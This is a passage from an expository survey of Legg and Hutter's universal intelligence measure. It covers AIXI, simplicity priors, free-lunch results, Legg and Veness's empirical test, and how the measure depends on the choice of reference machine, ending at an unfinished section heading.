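Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only two programs are left. One has 10 bits and alternates for ever, and the other has 20 bits and switches to printing only ones after the tenth digit. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is 0. If a 1 appears instead, the short program drops out and the long one makes all further predictions. (In reality, infinitely many programs always remain.)

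The method makes few mistakes if a short program generates the sequence. Suppose that program is 20 bits long. It never drops out, so the total weight of the remaining programs never falls below its own weight, 2^(−20). The total starts at no more than 1, and each wrong prediction at least halves it, because the programs that predicted the wrong digit held at least half the weight and now drop out. The method can therefore make at most 20 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

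AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends this method to environments that respond to what the agent does. It weights every environment by 2^(−K), updates the weights as observations and rewards come in, and considers every way the interaction could continue. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

A toy example has only two games, each lasting two rounds, and the player presses left or right in each round. In the first game, which takes 10 bits to describe, pressing left earns a reward of 1/2 each time. In the second, which takes 12 bits, pressing right earns 1/2 each time. The first game gets four times the weight because its description is two bits shorter.

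| | Left pays (weight 4) | Right pays (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Press left, then whichever side pays | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Press right, then whichever side pays | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Press at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

AIXI would follow the second row. No agent can beat AIXI's weighted total, in this case or over all computable environments, because AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises it. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that the measure captures intelligence or that AIXI is intelligent.

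AIXI is not the best agent in every environment either. The agent in the third row beats it when right is the rewarded action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, some environment rewards only what the first one does at that point, and another rewards only what the second one does, so each agent does better than the other somewhere, even if one of them is foolish.

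### From random actions to planning

*Universal Intelligence* ranks several simple agents to check that the order looks sensible. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom, because it can't exploit any pattern. A basic learner ranks higher. It records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, then picks the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

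The basic learner also ranks above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue would score very well at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has little weight. Deep Blue is useless in most other environments, including the simplest.

The basic learner misses some easy patterns. In one environment, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate between up and down. The basic learner can't discover this because its table doesn't record its last action. A learner that tracks the last two rounds can, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

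A learner that also plans two rounds ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate its advantage with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward each round. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down in the next round brings a much larger reward, so a climb and a slide earn a little over five times as much as two rounds of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb.

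This order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally, without calculating any scores. Leike's result implies that each of these agents does worse than the one below it in some environments. For example, a learner with a bigger table usually needs more rounds to fill it. Legg and Hutter have to assume that such environments carry too little weight to reverse the order, and they admit that more complex agents are usually hard to rank in theory.

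### Free lunches under simplicity weights

When critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems against universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems use a uniform average and their measure doesn't. This is correct, but Igel and Toussaint showed for search that algorithms can also tie under uneven weights. Establishing that simplicity weights give some algorithms an advantage therefore takes a further proof.

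Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that a learner can do better than chance on average when possibilities with shorter descriptions get more weight. Suppose a player has opened all but three boxes in a very long row and found a coin in every one. A short program can describe a row with a coin in every box, so the weight of this filling stays above a fixed value however long the row is. The seven other fillings that fit the data each have at least one empty box, and specifying where the empty boxes are takes more bits as the row gets longer, so their weight shrinks. In a long enough row, the player should therefore bet on three more coins. For any other contents of the opened boxes, the player can guess in a way that is wrong no more than half the time on average. The player's overall error is therefore below one half, compared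 with exactly one half for every player when all fillings have equal weight.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it doesn't say how far below one half the error falls. They get a much stronger bound for a learner that always adopts the simplest function that fits its examples. If the true function has complexity K and the learner has seen a small share *θ* of its *n* inputs, the error is at most about 2K/(*nθ*). For example, if a function on a million inputs has a complexity of 500 bits and the learner has seen a tenth of the inputs, the error is at most on the order of 1%.

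The examples must be varied, though. Suppose the task is to give the first digit of each binary number from 0000 to 1111, and the learner sees only the first eight numbers, which all start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always answer 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the examples at random would avoid this. No computer can run this ideal learner, although ordinary compression programs might approximate it.

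Simplicity weights help less with search, but Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that these weights still break the tie between search methods once there are enough options. If one of a million boxes holds a coin, a short program can place it in the first box, while specifying a typical box takes about 20 bits. The two arrangements therefore have different weights, but a tie requires equal weights for arrangements that differ only by a shuffle.

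But they also prove that the expected number of looks still grows in proportion to the number of boxes, whatever the search method, so a better search can reduce it only by a constant factor. The fillings with a single coin are fairly simple, and together they keep at least a fixed share *c* of the weight however many boxes there are. If each of these fillings were equally likely, any search of *n* boxes would need (*n* + 1)/2 looks on average, as in the earlier example of a million boxes. The overall average is therefore at least *c*(*n* + 1)/2.

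That factor could be enormous, and the free lunch is small only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the problem. In a related bound for searches that a computer can run, the constant is on the order of 2^(−100) if the search program is 100 bits long. A constant this small allows one search to be vastly faster than another on any problem of realistic size, and Everitt and his co-authors warn against reading the result too pessimistically.

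### Legg and Veness's test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces some string, we would need to rule out every shorter program, but no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. AIXI's choices are even harder to compute. Leike proves that no program can settle on them, even if it may revise its answers indefinitely, although such a program can settle on choices that are nearly as good.

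Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could exploit, and nobody can check a sequence for every such pattern. Statisticians test for many patterns instead. If "random" meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it leaves open whether anyone can estimate the score well enough to use it.

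One approach is to estimate complexity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the Coding Theorem Method, which runs many small programs and treats the most frequent outputs as the simplest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided the need for complexity values by generating programs from random bits and using each one as an environment. A given 20-bit program then appears 1,024 times less often than a given 10-bit one, so a plain average over the sample already has the right weights. This average counts every program for an environment, not only the shortest.

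Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces a random value. They discarded programs that never read input, never wrote output, or took more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stayed within that limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and each program ran once as written and once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so an agent acting at random would score zero.

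They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. The table gives the order after 100,000 rounds per program.

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Models the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough version of AIXI |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
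| 4 | Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random and scores zero |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. With fewer rounds, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns slowly. Its score rose steadily as it simulated more futures. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20 made no real difference.

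The test shows that estimating the measure can produce a sensible ranking of small learning programs. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because all six agents are simple programs playing abstract games, and the experimenters already knew which order they would regard as right.

### Simple environments, slow agents and human scores

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

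Fewer than 2^101 programs have 100 bits or less, so infinitely many environments need longer programs. The weights of all environments add up to a finite total, so, as with any such infinite list, some finite set must carry at least 99% of the weight. It is less clear how long the programs in that set are. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can nearly double the number of environments, so those with longer programs may together hold a substantial share of the weight.

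Almost 40% of the environment programs that Legg and Veness sampled had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had more than twenty. By thirty symbols, or roughly 100 bits, many environments seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them. The environments that dominate the score are therefore not all trivial. But a full description of running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits, so skill at it would add almost nothing to the score directly. Anyone who wants to use the measure for such tasks has to argue that agents that do well in environments with short programs will also run hospitals well.

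Alexander proposes to compare two agents by an election in which each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward there, whatever the margin. A mathematical object called a free ultrafilter determines which infinite sets of environments are enough to win. This method gives simple environments no extra weight, but no finite group of environments can affect the result, so an agent could do better in every situation that people will ever face and still lose. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can construct an explicit free ultrafilter, and Alexander offers the method for proving theorems, not for ranking actual systems.

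Another objection is that universal intelligence doesn't account for the computing resources an agent uses. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers would score as well as an ingenious program that gave the same answers. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they care only about how well an agent works. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is convincing for memory and energy but less so for time. In their framework, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent could think for a century before each move without lowering its score, even though a real task such as treating an emergency patient can't wait that long.

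Humans might also score poorly. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they say that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so some learning algorithms might not be far behind. Legg and Veness cite a little evidence for this from experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning, the method behind three of the agents in the table. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

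Randomly generated environments also fail to test much of what people are good at, such as dealing with others. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) discusses a proposal to populate new environments with algorithms that have already taken the test, since generating social agents from scratch could take thousands of years.

If humans scored low on the measure, it would be a poor guide to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though still consistent. A program could outscore people across all computable environments and still be worse than they are in most domains that interest them.

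*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure as a theoretical scale. It describes intelligence as a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores with AIXI at the far end, and therefore treats a precise threshold for superintelligence as unnecessary. This orders the concepts, but without an estimate of the human score, we can't use it to determine how far above people any given machine is.

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, is a related test that may be easier to apply to current systems. Test takers fill in missing letters in sequences, and each question is graded by a computable form of complexity that also accounts for running time. An easy question is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g because the sequence a, c, e, g alternates with a, z, y, x. People have taken the test with plausible results. *Artificiality's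 First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test for "supraintelligence" that uses large language models as its point of reference. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the original C-test was that it only measures prediction, so it can't show whether an agent would explore an unfamiliar environment or plan its actions there.

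## Does the choice of reference machine make the measure arbitrary?

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the reference machine, in effect a programming language. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, whose programs mostly manipulate lists, would give large weights to environments that are easy to describe with lists. A machine resembling Prolog, whose programs consist of logical rules, would do the same for environments that follow such rules. An agent that is good with lists could outscore one that is good with rules on the first machine but score lower on the second.

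The difference can be extreme. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results as zeros and ones. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that prints this record is almost certainly about a million bits long. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes another language in which the one-bit program 0 prints exactly this record, so the record's Kolmogorov complexity is one bit. If a program starts with 1, the language removes that digit and runs the rest as an ordinary program. It can therefore run everything an ordinary language can, and the definition of Kolmogorov complexity allows it, even though it looks rigged.

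### The invariance theorem

A reference machine must be universal, which means that it can run programs from any other computer once it has an interpreter for them. Suppose an interpreter for language U, written in language V, takes 500 bits. Putting it in front of any U program gives a V program that does the same thing and is only 500 bits longer. This also works in the other direction, with a different interpreter. If *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, then

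|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

for every object *x*. This is the invariance theorem. The constant *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*, so it matters less for more complex objects. If *c* is 500 and *x* has a complexity of a million bits in one language, the other language can change that by at most 0.05%.

Because of the theorem, changing the reference machine does little harm to prediction on long sequences. If a 20-bit program generates a sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most 20 wrong predictions. In another language the same sequence has a complexity of at most 520 bits, so the method makes at most 520 errors, even if the sequence runs to a trillion digits. But a limit of 520 errors guarantees nothing for a sequence of only 500 digits. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for any fixed length, one can choose a machine that spreads Solomonoff's starting weights over the possible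 sequences in any way one likes.

*Universal Intelligence* uses the invariance theorem to argue that Kolmogorov complexity is nearly independent of the reference machine. But the measure weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a change of *c* bits in complexity multiplies or divides its weight by 2^*c*. Even a small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose only two environments mattered, and agent A earned a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B did the opposite. If the first environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the second has 5, A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/32. If another reference machine swaps the two complexities, B wins by the same margin, although each complexity has changed by only 2 bits.

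The theorem does imply that an agent's score on one machine is at least its score on the other divided by 2^*c*. But even if *c* is only 7, an agent that scores 0.9 on one machine is guaranteed only 0.007 on the other.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, and they say the order of their own simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Yet in the same list of the measure's virtues, they call it objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria", which is too strong a claim if somebody has to choose the machine.

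### Hibbard's objection

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2009) proves in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, by choosing a suitable universal machine, one can make any single computable environment determine every agent's score to within any chosen margin of error. For a margin of 0.001, the machine works as follows.

1. The program 1 runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2.
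2. A program that starts with between one and ten zeros, followed by a 1, never produces anything.
3. A program that starts with eleven zeros runs whatever comes after them as an ordinary program.

Every other environment needs at least eleven extra bits, so their combined weight is at most 1/2,048. If an agent scores V in the chosen environment, its universal intelligence is at least V/2 and less than V/2 + 0.001.

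Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learner, partly because chess takes many bits to describe. But if the chosen environment is a game of chess against a mediocre opponent, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, almost the highest score any agent can get, and the basic learner scores close to zero.

Giving every environment the same weight wouldn't solve the problem. Hibbard considers environments with a finite number of states, none of which ever recurs, and gives the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because past behaviour in these environments contains no information about the future. A useful measure must therefore favour some environments, and Hibbard's construction shows that preferring short programs doesn't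 determine which ones.

### Why bad starting weights can trap an agent

A forecaster who expects rain every day finds out each evening whether it rained, and that evidence corrects any mistake. But someone who wrongly believes that shellfish would kill her never eats any, so she never gets the evidence that would correct her.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons in each round. The left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 1, but the agent starts with a 90% belief that pressing it once will permanently end all rewards. It therefore expects 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round from switching to the right button, which is less than 0.5, so it keeps pressing left. Both of its hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for pressing left, so its beliefs stay at 90% and 10% however long it plays. It receives half the reward it could get, even though its rewards always match its predictions.

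AIXI can get stuck in the same way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes but generally not of other actions. They conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. Hutter invented AIXI and helped devise the measure, and he and Leike describe their results as "entirely negative".

Each reference machine produces a prior that gives every computable environment some weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that scores also lie between 0 and 1.

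### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent cares only about its first *m* rounds and has two possible actions in each. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine sends the environment the action the agent didn't choose. All keys have the same length, so they have equal weight.

The table shows what happens over two rounds in an environment that pays 1/2 each time the agent presses left.

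| Key | Always press left | Press left, then right | Press left, then repeat if paid and switch if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same tie occurs in every environment, so all agents have equal intelligence on this machine. AIXI regards all actions as equally good, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The measure still gives shorter programs more weight, but the result is the same as in a no-free-lunch theorem.

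Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. It must also be built for a particular *m*. If the agent's planning horizon grows and the machine stays the same, the proof no longer works.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. For the policy "do nothing", they define an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where the reward is always 0. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small number.

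If *ε* is 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or 100 to 1. This ratio stays the same as long as the agent does nothing, because the two environments produce the same observations and rewards until the agent breaks the rule. An agent that breaks the rule gets nothing in the first environment and at most 1 in the second, so it can expect at most 1/101, or slightly less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and many environments give some reward to an agent that does nothing.

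This also makes AIXI do badly at tasks that look easy. Suppose it earns 1 for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy it has to follow gets only every third digit right. AIXI never departs from the policy, so it earns 1/3 per digit on average, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. The trap doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the next reward, because, as Leike and Hutter put it, "no threat of hell can deter it".

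### Scores near the bottom and the top

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if it and the measure use the same reference machine. If they use different ones, it can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter start with an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. A table of its actions over a long enough opening period gives a computable policy that scores almost as low, because later rewards hardly count. They then construct the dogmatic prior for that policy. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy for the whole opening period, so it scores within any chosen distance of the minimum on the original measure, even though it picks the actions it estimates will earn the most reward.

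One can also keep AIXI fixed and rig the measure against it. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left, and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that presses left first and 1 forever to any other agent. The rigged measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary mixture the remaining 0.01. The ordinary scores in the table are only examples.

| | Rigged environment (weight 0.99) | Ordinary mixture (weight 0.01) | Total score |
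|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which presses left first | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| An agent that always presses right | 1 | 0.3 | 0.993 |

AIXI scores at most 0.01 even if it earns every possible reward in the ordinary mixture, and its rival scores at least 0.99 even if it earns none. No agent with a fixed first action scores between 0.01 and 0.99. Hibbard had already seen this possibility in the extended version of his paper (2008), which describes an environment, based on a table of AIXI's possible behaviour, that gives AIXI no reward and another agent full reward for the first *n* rounds.

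Any computable policy can also score within *ε* of the maximum. For example, the dogmatic prior for "do nothing" makes AIXI do nothing until the remaining rewards matter little. If the measure uses the same prior, AIXI gets the highest score, and an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high because it behaves almost identically.

Leike and Hutter also prove the result, mentioned earlier, that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. A change of reference machine can therefore take away any agent's lead over another. Hutter had already proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but this doesn't set AIXI apart, because the same is true of every agent. The proof needs only environments with a finite number of states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

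Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, explores more, and on average its results approach the best still available to it in any computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. But it could meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer affect its results. It also has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Extra exploration may make up for an agent's bad starting weights, but it doesn't correct bad weights in a measure.

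Each of these proofs shows that bad reference machines exist by constructing one for the purpose. The proofs refute the claim that universal intelligence gives every agent one objective score, but they don't show that scores would differ much between two machines that people would seriously propose. The measure could still be useful if there were a principled way to exclude the bad machines.

### Small and natural machines

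Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states. This would exclude many rigged machines, because a small machine can't have a million coin tosses or a detailed table of AIXI's behaviour built into it. But a machine with more symbols often needs fewer states, so someone has to decide how to count the two when measuring size. The smallest machine by some count may also give high weight to odd environments.

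In the 2009 paper, Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in operations on numbers, because numbers describe much of the physical world. The extended version adds a minimum and a maximum program length, so that a few very short programs can't dominate the score. With only finitely many programs, the weights could even favour longer ones. Hibbard sees some reason to do this, since the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer ones are harder. But that isn't always true. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

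Legg and Veness also consider reference machines that resemble the real world. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. A more complete one would simulate reality, with each challenge coming up about as often as it does in life. This seems a sensible way to measure useful ability, but such a machine encodes a task distribution for our world as a programming language, so it brings back the choice that universal intelligence was supposed to avoid.

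Another proposal is to require symmetry. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that it is hard to identify properties that would make one universal machine better than another, and suggests symmetry conditions on the resulting measure as candidates. The reversed rewards in Legg and Veness's test provide a simple symmetry. They cancel the effect of the environment that punishes AIXI's first action, because the reversed version rewards that action equally.

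They don't stop a designer who is willing to wait one round. Suppose the first round gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, after which repeating the first action leads to rewards of 0 forever and switching leads to rewards of 1 forever. In the reversed twin, the first round gives 0, repeating leads to 1 forever, and switching leads to 0 forever. An agent that repeats an action that was rewarded and switches after one that wasn't, as a sensible learner might, gets 0 in every later round of both environments.

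### Müller's random walk

Müller hoped to identify the natural computers by comparing computers with one another. The language that prints the million coin tosses can run ordinary programs with one extra bit. An ordinary language needs about a million extra bits to imitate that language, because the interpreter has to contain the whole record of tosses. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate.

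To test the idea, Müller imagines feeding random bits to a computer. After reading some of them, it may behave exactly like another computer for the rest of the input, which counts as a step to that computer in a random walk. From the rigged language, the walk reaches the ordinary one with probability 1/2 after a single bit. The probability of going back through the interpreter is around 2^(−1,000,000), so a walk between these two would spend nearly all its time at the ordinary language. If the walk over all universal computers spent a fixed share of its time at each one in the long run, these shares (called a stationary distribution) would be natural weights. One could then use them to average over the computers instead of choosing one.

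Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that enters the chain may therefore follow it forever.

A second proof helps explain the failure. Suppose we describe a box of gas by a string of zeros and ones. We could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and switching between the two formats renames each string as another. The set of all universal computers looks the same after any such renaming, so a string would have to have the same probability as every string it can be renamed as. But any string can be renamed as infinitely many others. If they all had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if every string had probability zero, the total would be zero instead of 1.

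Müller thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason. Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set, and renaming the outputs gives another set that is just as good. This is a strong argument that there is no one correct reference machine. It doesn't make all machines equally good, since the language with the million coin tosses is still far harder to imitate than the ordinary one.

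### Short interpreters in both directions

One could start with a familiar machine and accept any other that is close to it, instead of looking for the best machine. Two machines would count as close if each could run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The table shows roughly how the machines above would fare, leaving out some fixed overhead in the last column.

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to imitate it on an ordinary machine |
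|---|---|---|
| Müller's, with the coin tosses | 1 | About a million |
| Hibbard's, with a margin of 0.001 | 11 | Enough to describe the chosen environment |
| Indifference prior for *m* rounds | *m* | Enough to specify *m* |
| Dogmatic prior with *ε* = 0.01 | 7 | Enough to describe the policy and *ε* |

Müller's machine fails this test in the second direction. But "do nothing" is a very short policy, so a dogmatic machine that enforces it could pass in both directions. A limit below 7 bits would exclude it for *ε* = 0.01, but interpreters between ordinary programming languages are far longer, so such a limit would exclude nearly every other machine too. And as Leike and Hutter observe, the test still requires choosing the machine that all others must be close to.

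### Does it matter in practice?

Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. They had expected a fairly simple and natural machine to give sensible results, and the BF machine in their test did. Besides changing the number of symbols on its tape, they used more cells for the observation and swapped the order of the observation and the reward, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. Raising the limit on computing time had no measurable effect.

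This is some evidence that the measure is robust to small changes in the reference machine. BF was also the first and only machine Legg and Veness tried, so they hadn't picked it from many because it gave good results. But all the variants were still BF, and resizing a tape is a much smaller change than switching from Lisp to Prolog. The agents also differed a lot in ability, so their ranking was less likely to change than that of closely matched agents. Legg and Veness describe the result as one data point and say that other machines need testing.

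They also argue that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. Training would help an agent that only had to get used to Lisp instead of Prolog. It might not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, which could refuse to explore during training for the same reason it refuses during the test.

### Simplicity from a vantage point

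In the most recent answer, Ebtekar and colleagues give up on finding a neutral language. They point out that any set of preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity, since one can always invent a language in which the favoured things have short names. They propose asking instead how accessible something is to a particular observer. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full and shorter when compressed. Someone with internet access needs only a brief download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They use the term "information vantage point" for everything that an observer can already access.

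Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer U together with a string *q* that programs can read without its length counting toward theirs. For an AI system, *q* might contain its own code, its stored files and a snapshot of the web. If *q* includes an interpreter for a better language, a program can use that language by giving the interpreter's address, which takes far fewer bits than writing out the interpreter. The choice of U then matters much less, because a program needs few extra bits to use any language we know.

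From this vantage point, Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence *x* with a mixture called M^*q*, in which programs that are short given *q* weigh more. Ebtekar and colleagues measure a predictor's loss on *x* by L = log₂(1/probability it gave to *x*), so a predictor that gave *x* a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits. They compare M^*q* with any rival predictor μ_*p*, where *p* is the rival's code, including any data stored in it. They prove that

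L(M^*q*, *x*) − L(μ_*p*, *x*) ≤ MI^*q*(*p* : *x*) + constant.

The left side is the regret, which is how much more the mixture loses than its rival. MI^*q*(*p* : *x*) is the information that *p* contains about *x* beyond what is in *q*. It equals the number of bits by which access to *p* would reduce the mixture's loss. The constant depends only on U. A rival can therefore predict much better than the mixture only if the rival's code contains information about the answer that the observer lacks.

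Suppose *x* is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. The mixture loses about 1,000 bits, and a rival with the whole record in its code loses almost none. The regret is therefore about 1,000 bits, and the rival's code contains about 1,000 bits of information about *x*. If the code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to *x*, that information is close to zero, so the rival can't do much better than the mixture. A simpler bound based on the length of the rival's code would allow a regret of a million bits.

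This is a better account of prediction, because an observer's vantage point depends on what the observer has access to and isn't chosen the way a programming language is. The constant still depends on U, and a perverse U could make it large, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose U to keep it small.

However, the theorem is about a predictor facing a sequence that its predictions don't affect, whereas an agent's actions can affect what it observes. The agent with two buttons predicts every payment correctly, so its regret as a predictor is close to zero, but it earns half of what it could. Adding information to *q*, such as the records of someone who had pressed the right button, might correct the agent's mistake. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it limits errors about what the agent observes, and this mistake is about something the agent never observes. Ebtekar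 and colleagues mention AIXI-like agents built on M^*q* only as models that could help us anticipate the behaviour of future AI systems, and they prove no similar bound for rewards.

A vantage point could still improve the weights in a measure of acting agents. An environment that punishes every departure from doing nothing is about as easy to describe as one that punishes doing nothing, so if *q* doesn't favour either, they should roughly cancel out. This suggests that the dogmatic prior is contrived, but it doesn't prove that a given *q* avoids the problem. Real tasks would also gain weight. For example, if *q* contains a hospital simulator, a short command can start it.

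To compare agents fairly, someone would have to choose a single *q* for everyone to use. The contents of a 1960 library would give little weight to tasks that involve the internet, while a snapshot of today's web would give them a lot. Either would be a more reasonable choice than a machine that rewards doing nothing. But the resulting ranking would depend on what people in 1960 or today thought worth recording, much as a ranking over real-world tasks depends on the chosen task distribution.

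## Do real-world tasks have enough in common for one system to excel at most of them?

The no-free-lunch theorems are no obstacle to a superintelligence defined over real-world tasks, but these tasks might still have so little in common that each needs its own system. Whether one system can excel at most of them is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs match the examples it receives.

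### Patterns in real data

Almost all possible functions have no pattern, so a learner can do well on real tasks only if those tasks belong to the minority that have one. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) checked whether they do by compressing the labels in real datasets. A label is the answer a learner has to predict, such as whether an email is spam.

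Writing out the labels of 10,000 emails takes 10,000 bits. Suppose a filter is 95% confident about each email and is right 95% of the time. A standard compression method can use its predictions to store the labels in about 2,900 bits, because it uses very few bits for emails the filter gets right and more for those it gets wrong. The recipient also needs the filter. If that takes 3,000 bits, the total is about 5,900, a saving of about 4,100. If coin tosses decided the labels, the chance of saving that much would be less than one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

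Goldblum and colleagues used small networks to compress the labels in tables of data from many fields and in two collections of photographs. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels were far smaller than the plain list, so coin tosses almost certainly didn't produce those labels. This is unsurprising, since people mostly collect data where they hope to find something predictable. The result doesn't show that the datasets have anything in common, because each could be simple in its own way.

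A better test is to take a learner designed for one kind of data and use it on another. Convolutional networks are designed for images, and their structure assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues trained them on tables about flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned into images with one pixel for each column, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well. One can calculate, from how far the trained networks could be compressed, a limit that their error on new cases is very unlikely to exceed, and this limit was close to the actual error. Their success therefore comes mostly from a general preference for simple functions rather than from their design for images.

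Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, have a similar preference. The researchers measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller versions did. This preference may not come only from human text, because GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, also favoured repetitive sequences when its parameters were still random, before it had been trained on any text.

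### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

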